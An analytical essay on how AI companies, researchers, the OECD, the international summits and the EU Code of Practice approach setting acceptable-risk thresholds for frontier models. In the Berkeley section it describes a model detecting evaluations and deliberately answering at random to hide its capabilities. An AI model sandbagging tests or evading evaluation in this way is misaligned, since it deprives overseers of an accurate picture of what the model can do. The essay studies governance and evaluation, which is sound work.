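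Analysts then build threat scenarios. They might start from a disaster, such as a cyberattack that crashes a financial market, and work back to what a model would have to contribute. Or they might start from something a model can do and ask how a criminal could misuse it. They use forecasts, expert workshops and tabletop exercises to work out who the attacker is, which tasks he would need help with, and what other tools he has.

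The company derives a capability threshold from the scenario. Meta, for example, gives "PhD level proficiency in biology" as a capability that could be essential to developing a biological weapon. Once a model reaches the threshold and the company has added any safeguards, the company has to judge whether the residual risk is acceptable.

The Forum says it aims to explain how developers keep risks "within acceptable levels", but most of its members rely on adverbs to describe those levels. OpenAI judges whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, Microsoft whether they "effectively reduce" potential harms, and Amazon whether they "appropriately mitigate" the risks. Meta rates a model as moderate, high or critical. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes Meta's promise to stop developing a critical model if it cannot reduce the danger. For lower-rated models,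 Meta itself weighs the risks against the benefits.

The Frontier Model Forum names no acceptable probability of harm. The closest it comes to a number is the British government's definition of a catastrophic event, one that kills more than 1,000 people or costs tens of billions of pounds, but this defines only the severity of an event. Government experts helped develop the general idea of safety frameworks, but the Forum describes no regulator or member of the public helping to choose an acceptable level of risk.

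Members also measure risk against different baselines. Anthropic compared a model without safeguards with the situation in 2023. Microsoft and Amazon compared theirs with the tools already available. Google said its precautions might depend on whether other developers took similar ones, since some are much less effective unless everybody takes them. The Forum warns that a fixed baseline could hold back a careful company while its rivals take fewer precautions, and that a moving one allows "risk creep", in which many small increases add up. As one compromise, it suggests that each developer keep its standards as strict as those prevailing in the industry at the time. A company that did so could not be the first to loosen its standards, but it could follow others that had.

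The Forum leaves open what level of risk is acceptable and how to weigh benefits against harms. It says the answers require "inclusive public discourse" and institutions that represent collective values, but doesn't propose who should organise that discussion, or when.

### Berkeley's intolerable risks

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, did propose figures. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) suggests thresholds for eight kinds of risk. The researchers held a roundtable in Berkeley in November 2024, published a draft for comment, and held an online workshop in December. The participants came from universities, companies, civil society and government. The acknowledgements list 32 of them, including a Chris Meserole, presumably the Forum's director, with a note that they don't necessarily endorse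 the recommendations.

The consultation changed the draft, which had covered only malicious uses of models' capabilities. After the workshops, and after European officials had published new draft rules, Raman and colleagues added slower harms, including large-scale discrimination and job losses that leave many people with no means to live. The Forum's condition about speed would exclude many of these harms, so the list of unacceptable outcomes depends partly on who writes it.

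Their most detailed threshold concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model presents an intolerable risk if, at any relevant stage of an attack, it does any of the following:

- It raises the attacker's probability of success by at least 25 percentage points.
- It raises the accuracy, completeness or another key quality of the attack plan by at least 25 points on a 100-point scale.
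- On other measures, it takes a non-expert at least halfway to expert performance, provided that this is a gain of at least 10 points.

Researchers would ask volunteers to plan a mock attack, some using the model and the internet and others using only the internet. Specialists would then grade the plans.

A limit of 25 percentage points may still allow a large increase in risk, because smaller gains at each stage of an attack can multiply. Suppose an attack has four stages and a group has a 10% chance of getting through each, independently of the others. Its overall chance of success is 1 in 10,000. A model that raises the chance at each stage to 30% stays under the limit every time but raises the overall chance to 81 in 10,000. If fifty such groups try each year and each success kills 10,000 people, the expected toll rises from 50 deaths a year to 4,050.

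Raman and colleagues offer their figures as illustrations, and they tell evaluators to consider how capabilities combine. They also say a threshold should ideally come with an explicit statement of how much risk is acceptable. Theirs doesn't have one, so it is hard to tell whether 25 points is strict or lax.

They also propose a limit on a model's ability to recognise tests, because a model that knows it is being tested could hide what it can do. Unless there is strong evidence that the model shares its developers' aims, they would consider the risk intolerable once it can tell a test from real use at least 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The developer should then stop scaling the model up. They admit that a deceptive model could keep its score at 50% by deliberately answering at random. OpenAI's Astra was found to recognise about half of its tests, but this doesn't show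 whether it exceeds the limit, because the score also depends on how often a model mistakes real use for a test.

The influence of these proposals on companies is hard to trace, partly because Anthropic already used something similar. Its tests included a "yellow line", a warning level, at a 25-point gain in accuracy, which Raman and colleagues describe as roughly equivalent to their own threshold. But they were stricter, and would call the risk intolerable at about that level, whereas Anthropic's "red line" came only when a non-expert could reach expert performance. When the Forum surveyed its members' thresholds four months later, it did not mention Berkeley's proposals. Raman and colleagues had offered them to companies and governments as a starting point for their own deliberations.

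The outside researchers want regulators, rather than companies, to make the final decision on the acceptable level of risk, because damage to infrastructure that a rich country could afford to repair may be a catastrophe in a poor one. They cite a 2024 survey of AI experts in which 51% to 78% agreed that third parties should set risk thresholds. They also want developers and officials to involve vulnerable groups. Their own meetings brought together experts and representatives of organisations, a broader group than the Forum's members, but did not include the public.

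### Who sets the limit in other industries

*Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, a report by Behrens and Özcan for the International Center for Future Generations, a research organisation, compares AI with nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. They do not name anyone they consulted, and they propose no AI threshold for companies or governments to adopt. The limits they quote come from other industries. American nuclear operators, for instance, must show that the chance of damage to a reactor's core is below 1 in 10,000 a year.

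Behrens and Özcan's main finding is that public authorities in all four industries define the acceptable level of risk and companies have to prove that they meet it, whereas AI companies define the level themselves. States may test an AI model only if the developer agrees. Behrens and Özcan call this an inversion of normal practice.

A public authority need not choose a single number for everything. Danish medicines regulators, for example, weigh each drug's benefits to patients against its harms, and they can revise their judgement as they collect more evidence after it goes on sale. The AI frameworks that Behrens and Özcan reviewed in October 2024 dealt only with the initial decision whether to release a model.

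They also compared how two companies would handle a model that could help a science student make a dangerous pathogen. Anthropic's framework at the time required it to halt both development and release until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI's required it to halt release but allowed development to continue. Because somebody could steal an unreleased model, the two companies had accepted different risks on the public's behalf.

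Behrens and Özcan want decision-makers to build agreement on how much risk humanity will accept in exchange for access to AI. They prefer an international agreement, reached in dialogue with groups that represent the people affected. Like Koessler and colleagues, they treat the acceptable level of risk as a public decision, but they don't say how officials should conduct the dialogue.

### The argument that developers have weakened safety standards

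Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, make a more hostile argument in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They contend that developers have taken over a decision that belongs to the public and replaced established safety standards with weaker ones. They write mainly about military uses of AI.

In safety engineering, a system counts as safe only if it meets a limit set in advance. Without a limit, engineers have nothing to test the system against. One common scale grades safety systems by how often they fail when needed. The lowest grade allows failure between 1% and 10% of the time, and the highest between 0.001% and 0.01%.

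They argue that in a democracy, society must set the limit. They rely on Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer and pioneer of risk analysis, who thought that technologists should measure risks and leave others to decide which to accept. He considered it a sign of autocracy when experts made that decision too. However, Starr himself recommended limits for nuclear power, though a recommendation still leaves the decision to someone else. British regulators worked out aviation's one-in-a-billion limit without asking passengers, as far as the usual account goes, but they were at least a public authority.

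The next premise is that no public body has agreed on a limit for AI, so developers have set their own. This is the best-supported part of the argument. SaferAI scored almost every company zero for consultation on acceptable risk, and the Forum treats the acceptable level of risk as an open question.

They then argue that developers have changed the meaning of safety terms. A traditional safety case shows that a system meets an existing limit, but they object that Google DeepMind's framework uses one to help set the limit. They also criticise developers' claims that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", because the developers don't specify how large or how likely a catastrophe they mean.

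The last premise is that these new standards are weaker. Developers benefit when their systems are used, and they can excuse extra risk by pointing to a race with China. If all the premises hold, companies are making life-and-death decisions that belong to elected and regulatory bodies, and are using weaker standards to make them.

There is less evidence for "weaker" than for the rest. Nobody can verify a promise that contains no number, or show that it is laxer than a failure rate of 0.01%. The argument is also stronger for some uses of AI than for others. The American armed forces already have a standard that defines acceptable risk, and a general test of a chatbot's abilities would be a poor substitute for it in a targeting system. A company that limits how much a chatbot may help a would-be poisoner has less of an established standard to replace.

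### What an industry forum can supply

Regulators set the safety limits for aircraft even though manufacturers know the most about them, which weakens the argument that AI companies should set thresholds because only they have the technical knowledge. The regulator's dependence on the company is a weakness in that arrangement. Boeing did not tell regulators or pilots critical facts about an automated flight-control feature, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed more than 300 people. American authorities responded by tightening oversight, as Behrens and Özcan note, and did not let Boeing decide what risk was acceptable.

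The defender could also say that shared thresholds prevent a race to the bottom. The Frontier Model Forum makes part of this argument when it says that a company may be unable to keep to a fixed standard unless the industry or the world has one too. If all six members keep to the same threshold, none loses customers to another member by doing so. But xAI was not a member in June 2025 and could have taken customers from all of them by using a looser threshold, and the Forum does not list policing its members among its purposes. Because membership is voluntary, the companies may also agree only on a threshold that the least cautious of them will accept.

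Even if every company kept to an agreed level of risk, that level could be wrong. If six companies all accepted a 2% yearly chance of disaster, they would have stopped undercutting each other on safety, but the people at risk might have chosen a limit of 0.1%.

The Forum is better placed to help companies measure risk in the same way. In October 2024 OpenAI planned to retest its models after every doubling of effective compute, roughly the computing power used in training adjusted for better methods. Anthropic planned to do so after a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind after a sixfold one. Companies could agree on a common interval, a common way of grading mock attack plans and a shared set of threat scenarios. Outsiders could then compare companies' results, and a regulator could use the same methods to check compliance with its own limit. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety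 Report 2026* (2026) described frameworks that still differed in their thresholds, in how often companies tested, and in the margin between a test result and the threshold.

Better measurement doesn't give the Forum authority to accept risk for other people. The Forum also has a conflict of interest, a problem experts raised in the OECD's 2024 consultation. Its member companies fund it and fill its board, and a strict threshold would delay their releases. Google DeepMind lists industry forums among the sources of its thresholds, and its parent company helps to run this one. Even if the Forum's staff are sincere, the board would probably scrutinize a proposed threshold more closely if it would have blocked a member's latest model than if every member already met it.

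## The OECD consultation of 2024 on thresholds for advanced AI

The day after sixteen companies promised thresholds in Seoul, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union said they planned to identify the thresholds at which the risks of frontier AI "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations" (AI Seoul Summit, *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity*, 2024). They would work with companies, civil society and academics, and they hoped to have proposals ready for consideration before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

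This wording committed the ministers to little, because it expressed only an ambition to develop proposals. They did not name the public among their partners, and they avoided the question of how much risk is acceptable. A threshold for severe risk marks the point at which a model needs safeguards. One of the ministers' examples was a model that could meaningfully help a non-state group obtain a biological weapon. Two governments could agree that such a model needs safeguards and still disagree about whether a 1% yearly chance of an attack would be tolerable with those safeguards in place.

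Britain, which co-hosted the summit, described the agreement in firmer terms. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* states that countries had agreed to develop "shared risk thresholds". The technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, said that they would "collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe". China took part in the discussions but did not sign.

### Six questions to anyone with a log-in

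Two months later the OECD opened a public consultation, citing the Seoul commitments as one of its reasons. Its secretariat acted on behalf of the three co-chairs of an expert group on the future of AI: Francesca Rossi of IBM, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and Michael Schönstein of the German chancellery. The call for views, *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems*, had a deadline of 10 September 2024, which the OECD later extended to 1 October.

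Anyone could respond from 26 July onwards, but they had to log in with an account from a company such as Google, Microsoft or Apple, or sign up with a comment-hosting service. The OECD promoted the consultation through its AI blog, by email and on LinkedIn. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gives the results and reports that 45 people and organisations took part.

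These channels mostly reach people who already follow AI policy, and the list of participants reflects this. Rossi answered her own group's consultation. The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio also responded, as did Eva Behrens, whose comparison of AI with other industries had the same subject. Lennart Heim and Sara Hooker took part too, and each had written or co-written one of the three works that respondents recommended most. Anyone could respond, and one participant is listed as "Herp Derpingson", but few outsiders seem to have done so.

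The table shortens the six questions, which the OECD also posted on the page where it collected comments, *Public consultation on AI risk thresholds* (2024). The numbers show how many participants gave each answer.

| Question | Commonest answers |
|---|---|
| Which publications have you found useful? | Koessler and colleagues (11) |
| Are thresholds based on computing power appropriate? | Only alongside other types (26); computing power is an imperfect proxy for risk (25) |
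| Which other types of threshold would be valuable? | Capability thresholds (19); thresholds based on the setting and number of users (14); risk thresholds (13) |
| How can governments or companies set thresholds and measure systems against them? | Expert assessment (12); scenario planning (10); public consultation (8); existing safety standards (8) |
| What should be required of systems that exceed a threshold? | Continuous monitoring and testing (15); accountability and liability (13) |
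| What else should the OECD keep in mind? | No separate count |

The OECD asked a separate question about computing power because lawmakers had begun to use it to set thresholds. European law singles out models whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and an American executive order, since rescinded, used 10²⁶. Regulators can measure computing power easily, but fourteen participants pointed out that a fixed number soon goes out of date because better methods let developers achieve more with less computing.

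The OECD did not ask in any of its six questions how much risk is acceptable. The fourth question, on how to set thresholds, came closest. Eight participants replied that the public should be consulted, but that is advice about procedure. A participant who thought that AI companies should impose no more than a one in a million yearly chance of a disaster would have had to say so under "what else". The OECD acknowledged in its call for views that deciding when a system's risks are unacceptable can involve human values, such as social and legal norms, as well as technical factors.

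Some participants discussed limits on the probability and severity of harm. One objected that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability", but people could still say what limit they want even if the risk is hard to estimate.

In its submission, *Comments of ACT*, ACT | The App Association, a trade association for small technology companies, supported "responsible and pro-innovation governance" and urged the OECD to align with two ACT documents, a set of AI policy principles and a framework for healthcare AI. The one-page letter does not specify a level of risk, but the OECD had asked only for useful publications. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group, also sent comments, dated the day of the deadline.

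It is hard to say what the answers could have changed. A regulator that consults the public on a draft rule must then decide on that rule, but the OECD sets no limits for AI developers. It promised only that the results would inform further research and analysis for policymakers and industry. Schuett and colleagues describe the consultation as a supplement to a survey of experts, meant to catch views that the survey's fixed statements had missed.

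### The expert survey

The survey was much larger. In September and October 2024 the researchers invited 379 experts, 268 from the OECD's network and the rest well-cited AI researchers from outside it. Of these, 166 took part, though many skipped questions and only 116 finished. Two-thirds of those who finished lived in the United States, Britain, France or Canada.

Experts rated 98 statements from -2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The table gives the average scores for the statements about who should set thresholds and who should have a say. Between 124 and 128 people rated each of these statements.

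| Statement | Average score |
|---|---|
| **Thresholds should be set by:** | |
| stakeholder panels | 1.08 |
| governments and companies together | -0.03 |
| governments alone | -0.42 |
| companies alone for now, governments eventually | -1.03 |
| companies alone | -1.43 |
| **Thresholds should be set with input from:** | |
| academic and research institutions | 1.43 |
| civil society organisations | 1.28 |
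| intergovernmental organisations | 1.19 |
| AI companies | 1.12 |
| the people most affected by the risks | 1.04 |
| the public | 0.66 |

Of all 98 statements, experts disagreed most with letting companies set thresholds alone. They gave the second-lowest score to letting companies set them for now and governments later, roughly the arrangement in most countries at the time. Concerns about companies' incentives help explain these low scores. The statement that conflicts of interest can influence the setting of thresholds scored 1.54, the second-highest in the survey, and the statement that companies may downplay their risks to stay below a threshold scored 1.44.

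Experts distrusted companies as judges but still wanted their advice, scoring the statement about input from companies 1.12. These views are consistent, because the statement assumed that somebody else would set the thresholds. It is less easy to explain why experts rated advice from companies slightly above advice from the people most at risk, but that gap is only 0.08, too small to mean much with so few respondents. The gap of 0.46 between companies and the public is harder to dismiss.

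The low score for governments alone does not necessarily contradict Koessler and colleagues, who call regulators the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds, because "solely by governments" is ambiguous. Some respondents may have pictured officials who consult nobody, and others a regulator that consults widely and then decides, as aviation authorities do. The statement about panels is also ambiguous. The panel it describes is easy to support because it includes governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected parties, but the statement doesn't specify who would prevail if they disagreed.

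The statements also covered every type of threshold, so experts had to give a single score even if they wanted engineers to choose how much computing power should trigger extra tests and parliament to choose how many deaths are too many. The survey is therefore good evidence that these experts did not want companies to set thresholds alone, but weaker evidence about whom they would trust to decide what risk is acceptable.

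Respondents wanted some thresholds to specify what likelihood and size of harm would be acceptable (the statement scored 1.07), but the consultation did not ask them to suggest a level.

The answers are hard to interpret even on how such limits should be structured. Experts favoured a line above which risk is unacceptable (1.25), another below which it is broadly acceptable (0.91), and ALARP in between (0.90). Yet a statement calling for exactly these two lines scored only 0.02. Some experts may have wanted more tiers, or separate limits for deaths and economic damage, which scored 1.22. A few had probably lost track of the question by then, since the statement was one of thirteen on how many thresholds there should be.

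### The missing option

The questionnaire offered four ways to set an acceptable level of risk. Experts gave similar scores to surveys of expert opinion (0.63), limits from other industries (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59). They gave -0.02 to the fourth, inferring a level from the risks people already accept in everyday activities such as driving.

An average near zero can mean that few people had a view or that opposing views cancelled out. The published figures don't show which happened here, because the statement is neither among the five with the most neutral answers nor among the five that divided experts most. Schuett and colleagues don't explain the result. Experts may have doubted that a risk people choose, like driving, is a good guide to one that others impose on them. They may also have been unsure which activity to use as a benchmark, since people accept far more danger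 from motorcycles than from lifts.

A chart in the paper shortens this statement to "people's preferences", which wrongly suggests that the score measures whether respondents thought the public's wishes should count. The statement describes a method economists call revealed preference, in which analysts infer what people want from what they do, without asking them. Respondents could endorse a survey of the risk that "a diverse set of experts considers to be acceptable", but the questionnaire had no matching statement about a survey of what the public would accept.

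The four options leave out asking the public about acceptable risk because they are the methods that Koessler and colleagues had found in other industries. Jonas Schuett worked on both studies. The largest survey of experts on AI thresholds therefore did not test this approach. The nearest result is the 0.66 for public input, a term that could cover anything from a national vote to a comment form.

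### Where companies and others disagreed

Schuett and colleagues compared respondents from the private sector with everyone else and reported the five largest differences.

| Statement | Private sector | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Use computing power to identify systems that need closer scrutiny | -0.17 | 0.79 |
| Have separate thresholds for models that anyone can download | -0.42 | 0.52 |
| Companies should notify an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold | 0.50 | 1.33 |
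| The limits of existing tests make capability thresholds hard to set and evaluate | 0.67 | 1.46 |
| Base capability thresholds on risk thresholds | -0.08 | 0.70 |

The last row is the most relevant to acceptable risk. The full statement was that capability thresholds should be based on risk thresholds, so that a system with certain capabilities would probably pose an unacceptable risk. Applying it requires someone to first state what level of risk is unacceptable. Private-sector respondents were lukewarm about this, which fits the companies' habit of not stating that level.

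These differences may rest on very few people. The five private-sector averages are all multiples of 1/12 and the other five are all multiples of 1/33, which suggests that the researchers compared about 12 people with 33. The private-sector label is also broad, since the respondents who agreed to be named included staff of Microsoft, Google and IBM, but also consultants with no model to release. And with 98 statements to compare, some gaps would appear by chance. The gap on computing power is large enough to take seriously, but the table is a poor guide to what frontier developers think.

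### Does the public know enough?

Schuett and colleagues call their results suggestive rather than authoritative. The sample was small, and terms such as "future-proof" could be read in more than one way. Some respondents thought the survey assumed that more capable systems are always more dangerous, and four thought its fixed answers did not suit people who rejected its premises. The researchers also admit that they never asked directly whether thresholds are a good idea, and so may have implied that they are. When they presented early results to the OECD's expert group in November 2024, participants raised that question. According to the OECD's (2025) summary, participants thought a threshold suits cases where risk climbs steeply past some point, as with speed limits, but may not suit others.

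Some participants were wary of consulting too many people, because members of the public, including those most at risk, often lack technical knowledge and might have little of use to contribute. This is a strong objection for the consultation that the OECD actually held. Few people could say whether 10²⁵ calculations is a sensible threshold, and those who can't lose little by being left out.

The public's lack of technical knowledge is a weaker objection to asking about acceptable risk. At the November meeting, some experts distinguished the level of risk, which researchers can study, from the tolerance for it, which is a question of values. On that view, a bus driver who has never heard of a compute threshold can still judge whether a one in a thousand chance of a deadly epidemic is acceptable in exchange for faster drug discovery. The question is still hard, because people find small probabilities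 difficult to picture and would need to hear what the benefits are, who would get them, and how uncertain the estimates are. Without that preparation, an answer in a comment box could be nearly as uninformed about acceptable risk as about computing power. The objection therefore supports briefing people before asking them, rather than leaving the answer to experts, who bring values of their own.

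The findings also tended to omit the public. The summary of the November meeting lists as an area of agreement that thresholds need broader engagement "with the private sector, academia and civil society". Organised groups can speak for some members of the public, but they are unelected and choose their own causes.

### From Seoul to Paris to New Delhi

The governments that met in Seoul had hoped to have proposals ready by the Paris summit in February 2025. In the Centre for Future Generations' recommendations, *AI risk thresholds*, Bengüsu Özcan urged them to go further. She wanted countries to agree that international thresholds were needed and to adopt imperfect interim ones based on expert consensus, as regulators had done in radiology and food safety. Countries would then revise them at later summits. She also asked each country to commit to a national AI regulator by the end of 2025.

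The OECD and the British institute held a two-hour session on thresholds on 7 February, as an official side event. The programme, the OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2025), began with a presentation of the survey. Two panels then discussed how other industries use thresholds and how AI developers set theirs. The speakers came from Google DeepMind, Meta, the Frontier Model Forum, SaferAI, the EU's AI Office, the OECD's nuclear agency and other organisations.

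The OECD's account of the session includes the question "how safe is safe enough?", which was missing from its consultation. Participants warned against groupthink, since developers had mostly settled on the same few dangers and people with other expertise might have different priorities. They also called for continuous engagement among governments, developers, civil society, academics and the public. But the account records no proposed threshold and no plan for asking the public. It says the discussions had "started this urgent process". Nine months earlier, ministers had set themselves the aim of having proposals by the time of the session.

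The delay is partly defensible. Experts in the survey agreed that reliable ways of estimating AI risk were lacking (1.23) and that it was unclear which safeguards would be adequate for which capabilities (1.13). A government could reasonably hesitate to put a number that nobody could check into a treaty. But it could still have asked its citizens what risks they would tolerate, which takes time and doesn't depend on better tests.

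Campaigners were still asking for an agreement in September 2025, when the Global Call for AI Red Lines urged governments to agree on which capabilities and uses should be off limits. According to a post about the call on the OECD's AI site, thousands of citizens and experts had taken part in a separate consultation for the Paris summit, in which clear and enforceable red lines were a priority.

The next summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, was the fourth in the series and the first in the Global South (Nolan, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, 2026). Its published declaration (AI Impact Summit, 2026) lists 87 countries, the EU and a United Nations agricultural fund as endorsers. They include all 27 countries that signed in Seoul except Nigeria and Türkiye. The text does not contain the words "threshold", "frontier" or "risk". Seoul's ministers had planned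 to define dangerous capabilities, but the governments in New Delhi recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and of a shared collection of tools and benchmarks that countries may choose to use. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in the declaration.

Many more countries, including China and Russia, endorsed the New Delhi declaration than signed in Seoul, and their people are as exposed to a dangerous model as people in the Seoul countries. A text that so many governments will endorse is likely to lack substance. But the larger group did not take on the work on thresholds that the Seoul signatories had committed to, and the declaration contains no report of progress on thresholds and no explanation of why the subject was dropped.

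Attention then moved to the United Nations, which was preparing a global dialogue on AI governance. In March 2026 DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, published *From Delhi to Geneva, what’s next for AI governance?* DFRLab credited the Indian summit with moving the conversation beyond a few elite capitals, but criticised the summit for saying nothing about the UN's new bodies. It warned that the two efforts could develop separately.

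## The European Union's Code of Practice and the risk that companies declare acceptable

While the summits moved away from thresholds, the European Union was writing rules that oblige companies to decide whether their models' risks are acceptable. The AI Act, an EU law in force since August 2024, sets requirements for providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. Systemic risks arise from the capabilities of the most advanced models and could spread widely, harming public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model poses such risks if the computing power used to train it exceeds a threshold. Providers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from hackers.

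The Act doesn't specify how much systemic risk may remain. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies more detailed instructions on how to comply. The safety and security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) commits signatories to ensuring that the systemic risks from their models "are acceptable". Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must find another way to show that they comply with the Act. The chapter also states that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so regulators could still find that a company that did so had broken the Act.

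### Who took part in the drafting

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, began with a seven-week consultation that closed on 18 September 2024. It invited anyone "with relevant expertise and perspectives", particularly academics, companies, civil society organisations, copyright holders and public authorities. It received almost 430 submissions, according to the European Commission's *Industry, academia and civil society contribute to the work* (2024).

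Thirteen independent experts then drafted the Code, as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. Nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening meeting on 30 September, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The experts published a first draft in November, and the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports 354 written responses to it. The third draft appeared in March 2025 and the final text in July, two months after the Act's deadline.

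Companies that make general-purpose models also had their own workshops with the chairs. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation with the German campaign group LobbyControl, reports that fifteen American companies made up nearly half of the invitation list. About 350 other organisations could not attend, and insiders said that they never received the promised minutes. In the general meetings, these organisations had to submit questions in advance through an app and vote on them, and the AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. Participants could not unmute themselves or write comments. Civil society groups got a separate workshop only after the third draft, and one participant recalled the organisers telling them then that only minor changes were possible.

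Google made the opposite complaint to the Commission, that other participants heavily outweighed model developers. It was right about the number of organisations, but a company with a private workshop and a large policy team has more influence than a charity with one employee following the whole process. Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* adds that leading American providers had one-to-one meetings and saw the latest version of the text when others could not.

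The organisers have a better case than the critics allow. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, a think tank, told the investigators that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the Act did not require the Commission to include civil society. A voluntary code also needs companies to sign it, and the companies knew best which tests they could run. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that some observers praised the process as inclusive but thought that its speed and technical difficulty kept people out. More meetings would not have helped those people much if they couldn't follow the drafts.

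*Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reported that the two campaign groups also planned to complain to the European Ombudsman about alleged conflicts of interest among the consultants who supported the drafting. One of the firms, Wavestone, won a Microsoft partner award while working for the AI Office. A professor of public management whom the campaigners consulted said such ties were not automatically a conflict of interest. Insiders said the consultants mostly organised meetings and summarised comments, though a summary can omit inconvenient comments.

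Corporate Europe Observatory documents several changes in the third draft that technology companies had asked for. The draft relaxed some copyright rules, for example by asking companies only for "reasonable efforts" to obtain information about datasets from third parties. Google and Microsoft also argued, in identical wording, that large-scale illegal discrimination should move from the risks every company must assess to an optional list, and the third draft moved it there. This doesn't prove that their lobbying caused the change, but the concession was large, because a company that doesn't have to assess a risk doesn't have to decide whether it is acceptable. Corporate Europe Observatory's investigation contains no similar evidence about the rules for deciding which risks are acceptable.

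### What the drafters asked about acceptable risk

The 2024 consultation listed nine things that providers might do to assess risk. The first was "determining risk thresholds and risk tolerance", including acceptable levels of risk. Respondents could agree strongly, agree somewhat, stay neutral, disagree, or say they didn't know. The question was worded as if only providers might set an acceptable level, and it did not cover what that level should be.

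Respondents could challenge that assumption only in a 700-character comment box. In its response, *Multi-stakeholder Consultation Future-Proof AI Act* (2024), the Greek digital rights group Homo Digitalis asked that the Code define what counts as unacceptable risk and make clear who decides this, with support from independent assessors. The final Code requires companies to describe how they assign responsibility for risk internally, but it contains no general definition of unacceptable risk.

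The survey on the first draft came closer to asking what level of risk is acceptable. The AI Office's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) has separate questions on the conditions under which a company should proceed with a model and on outside input into that decision. It also asks about tiers of severity: "What will those tiers of severity be?" A respondent could have answered that an attack killing more than 100 people belongs in the top tier. But the question leaves out probability, and the next sentence asks whether a standard or consensus was already forming, which invites respondents to report what experts think.

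Participants had two weeks to fill in a 57-page form. Each answer about severity was limited to 500 characters, or roughly 80 words. The AI Office accepted answers only from approved participants, one per organisation, and promised to keep them confidential. Outsiders therefore can't check whether anyone proposed an acceptable level of risk, or whether the drafters considered it.

The wording on acceptable risk changed during the drafting. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2024), the first draft required companies to match dangerous capabilities with safeguards to keep systemic risks below an "intolerable level". METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, based its template *Safety and Security Framework* mainly on the third draft. The template opens with a heading for "known unacceptable risks", but the heading is METR's, so it is only indirect evidence of what that draft required.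 Under the final text, a company must explain how it decides that risks are acceptable, but it need not designate any tier as unacceptable. None of these versions seems to have set a numerical limit.

The drafters also dropped the first draft's provision on cost-benefit analysis in companies' safety reports. The final list of what a report must contain does not include this analysis, so a company can justify a risk as acceptable without stating what benefits it is weighing against the risk or who would receive them.

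### How a company decides that a risk is acceptable

The procedure is in Commitment 4 of the final text, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces in full. (The institute is a non-profit that campaigns on dangers from AI.) A company first identifies its model's systemic risks. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over a model. For each risk, the company must then:

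1. Define tiers, at least partly in terms of what the model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them. For risks outside the compulsory four, the company may use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable.
2. Describe how it will use the tiers to decide whether each risk, and all the systemic risks together, are acceptable.
3. Justify its belief that this method keeps the risks acceptable.
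4. Apply the criteria with a safety margin, to allow for weak tests, later improvements in the model and safeguards that fail.

If the risks are acceptable, the company may proceed. If they aren't, or soon won't be, it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

Suppose a company decides that a model reaches a dangerous tier when it solves 60% of a set of laboratory problems. If users have typically raised earlier models' scores by ten percentage points with better prompts and tools, the company might add a safety margin and require stronger safeguards at 50%. A model that scored 55% would then need those safeguards even though it had not reached the tier in the test.

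These rules improve on most of the frameworks that SaferAI graded. A company must cover both the overall risk and each separate risk, and write a justification that others can criticise. It must also estimate the probability and severity of each harm. But that estimate may be a word such as "moderate", and the company chooses the level that its justification must meet.

Because the Code requires one tier that the company's models have not yet reached, a company with three tiers must define a fourth when a new model reaches the third. This is sensible because the company always has to plan for the next danger. But it also means that the highest tier need not be a red line, and that the company can add tiers as its models become more capable. The company must record in a changelog how and why it changed its framework, which is more than xAI had to do when its draft thresholds disappeared.

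### Where other people come in

The AI Office and other outsiders appear at several points in the procedure:

| Stage | What outsiders contribute or receive | Effect on the acceptable level |
|---|---|---|
| Listing the risks | The company takes account of relevant information from the AI Office and its scientific panel | May add a risk to the list |
| Studying the risks | The company may interview experts or survey ordinary people, for example about a model's effects on them | None required |
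| Writing the framework | The company describes whether, and how, outsiders such as governments influence its decision to proceed | "They don't" is a permissible answer |
| Confirming the framework | The AI Office receives an unredacted copy within five business days | The Office can question the criteria |
| Testing the model | Independent evaluators normally take part | Better evidence of how dangerous the model is |
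| Releasing the model | The AI Office receives the company's justification and an account of any outside influence | The Office can object, but its approval is not a condition of release |

The third row resembles the promise companies made in Seoul to explain how, "if at all", they involved outsiders. The procedure mentions surveys of ordinary people only in the second row, where they are suggested as a way to find out how models affect people, not how much risk people would accept.

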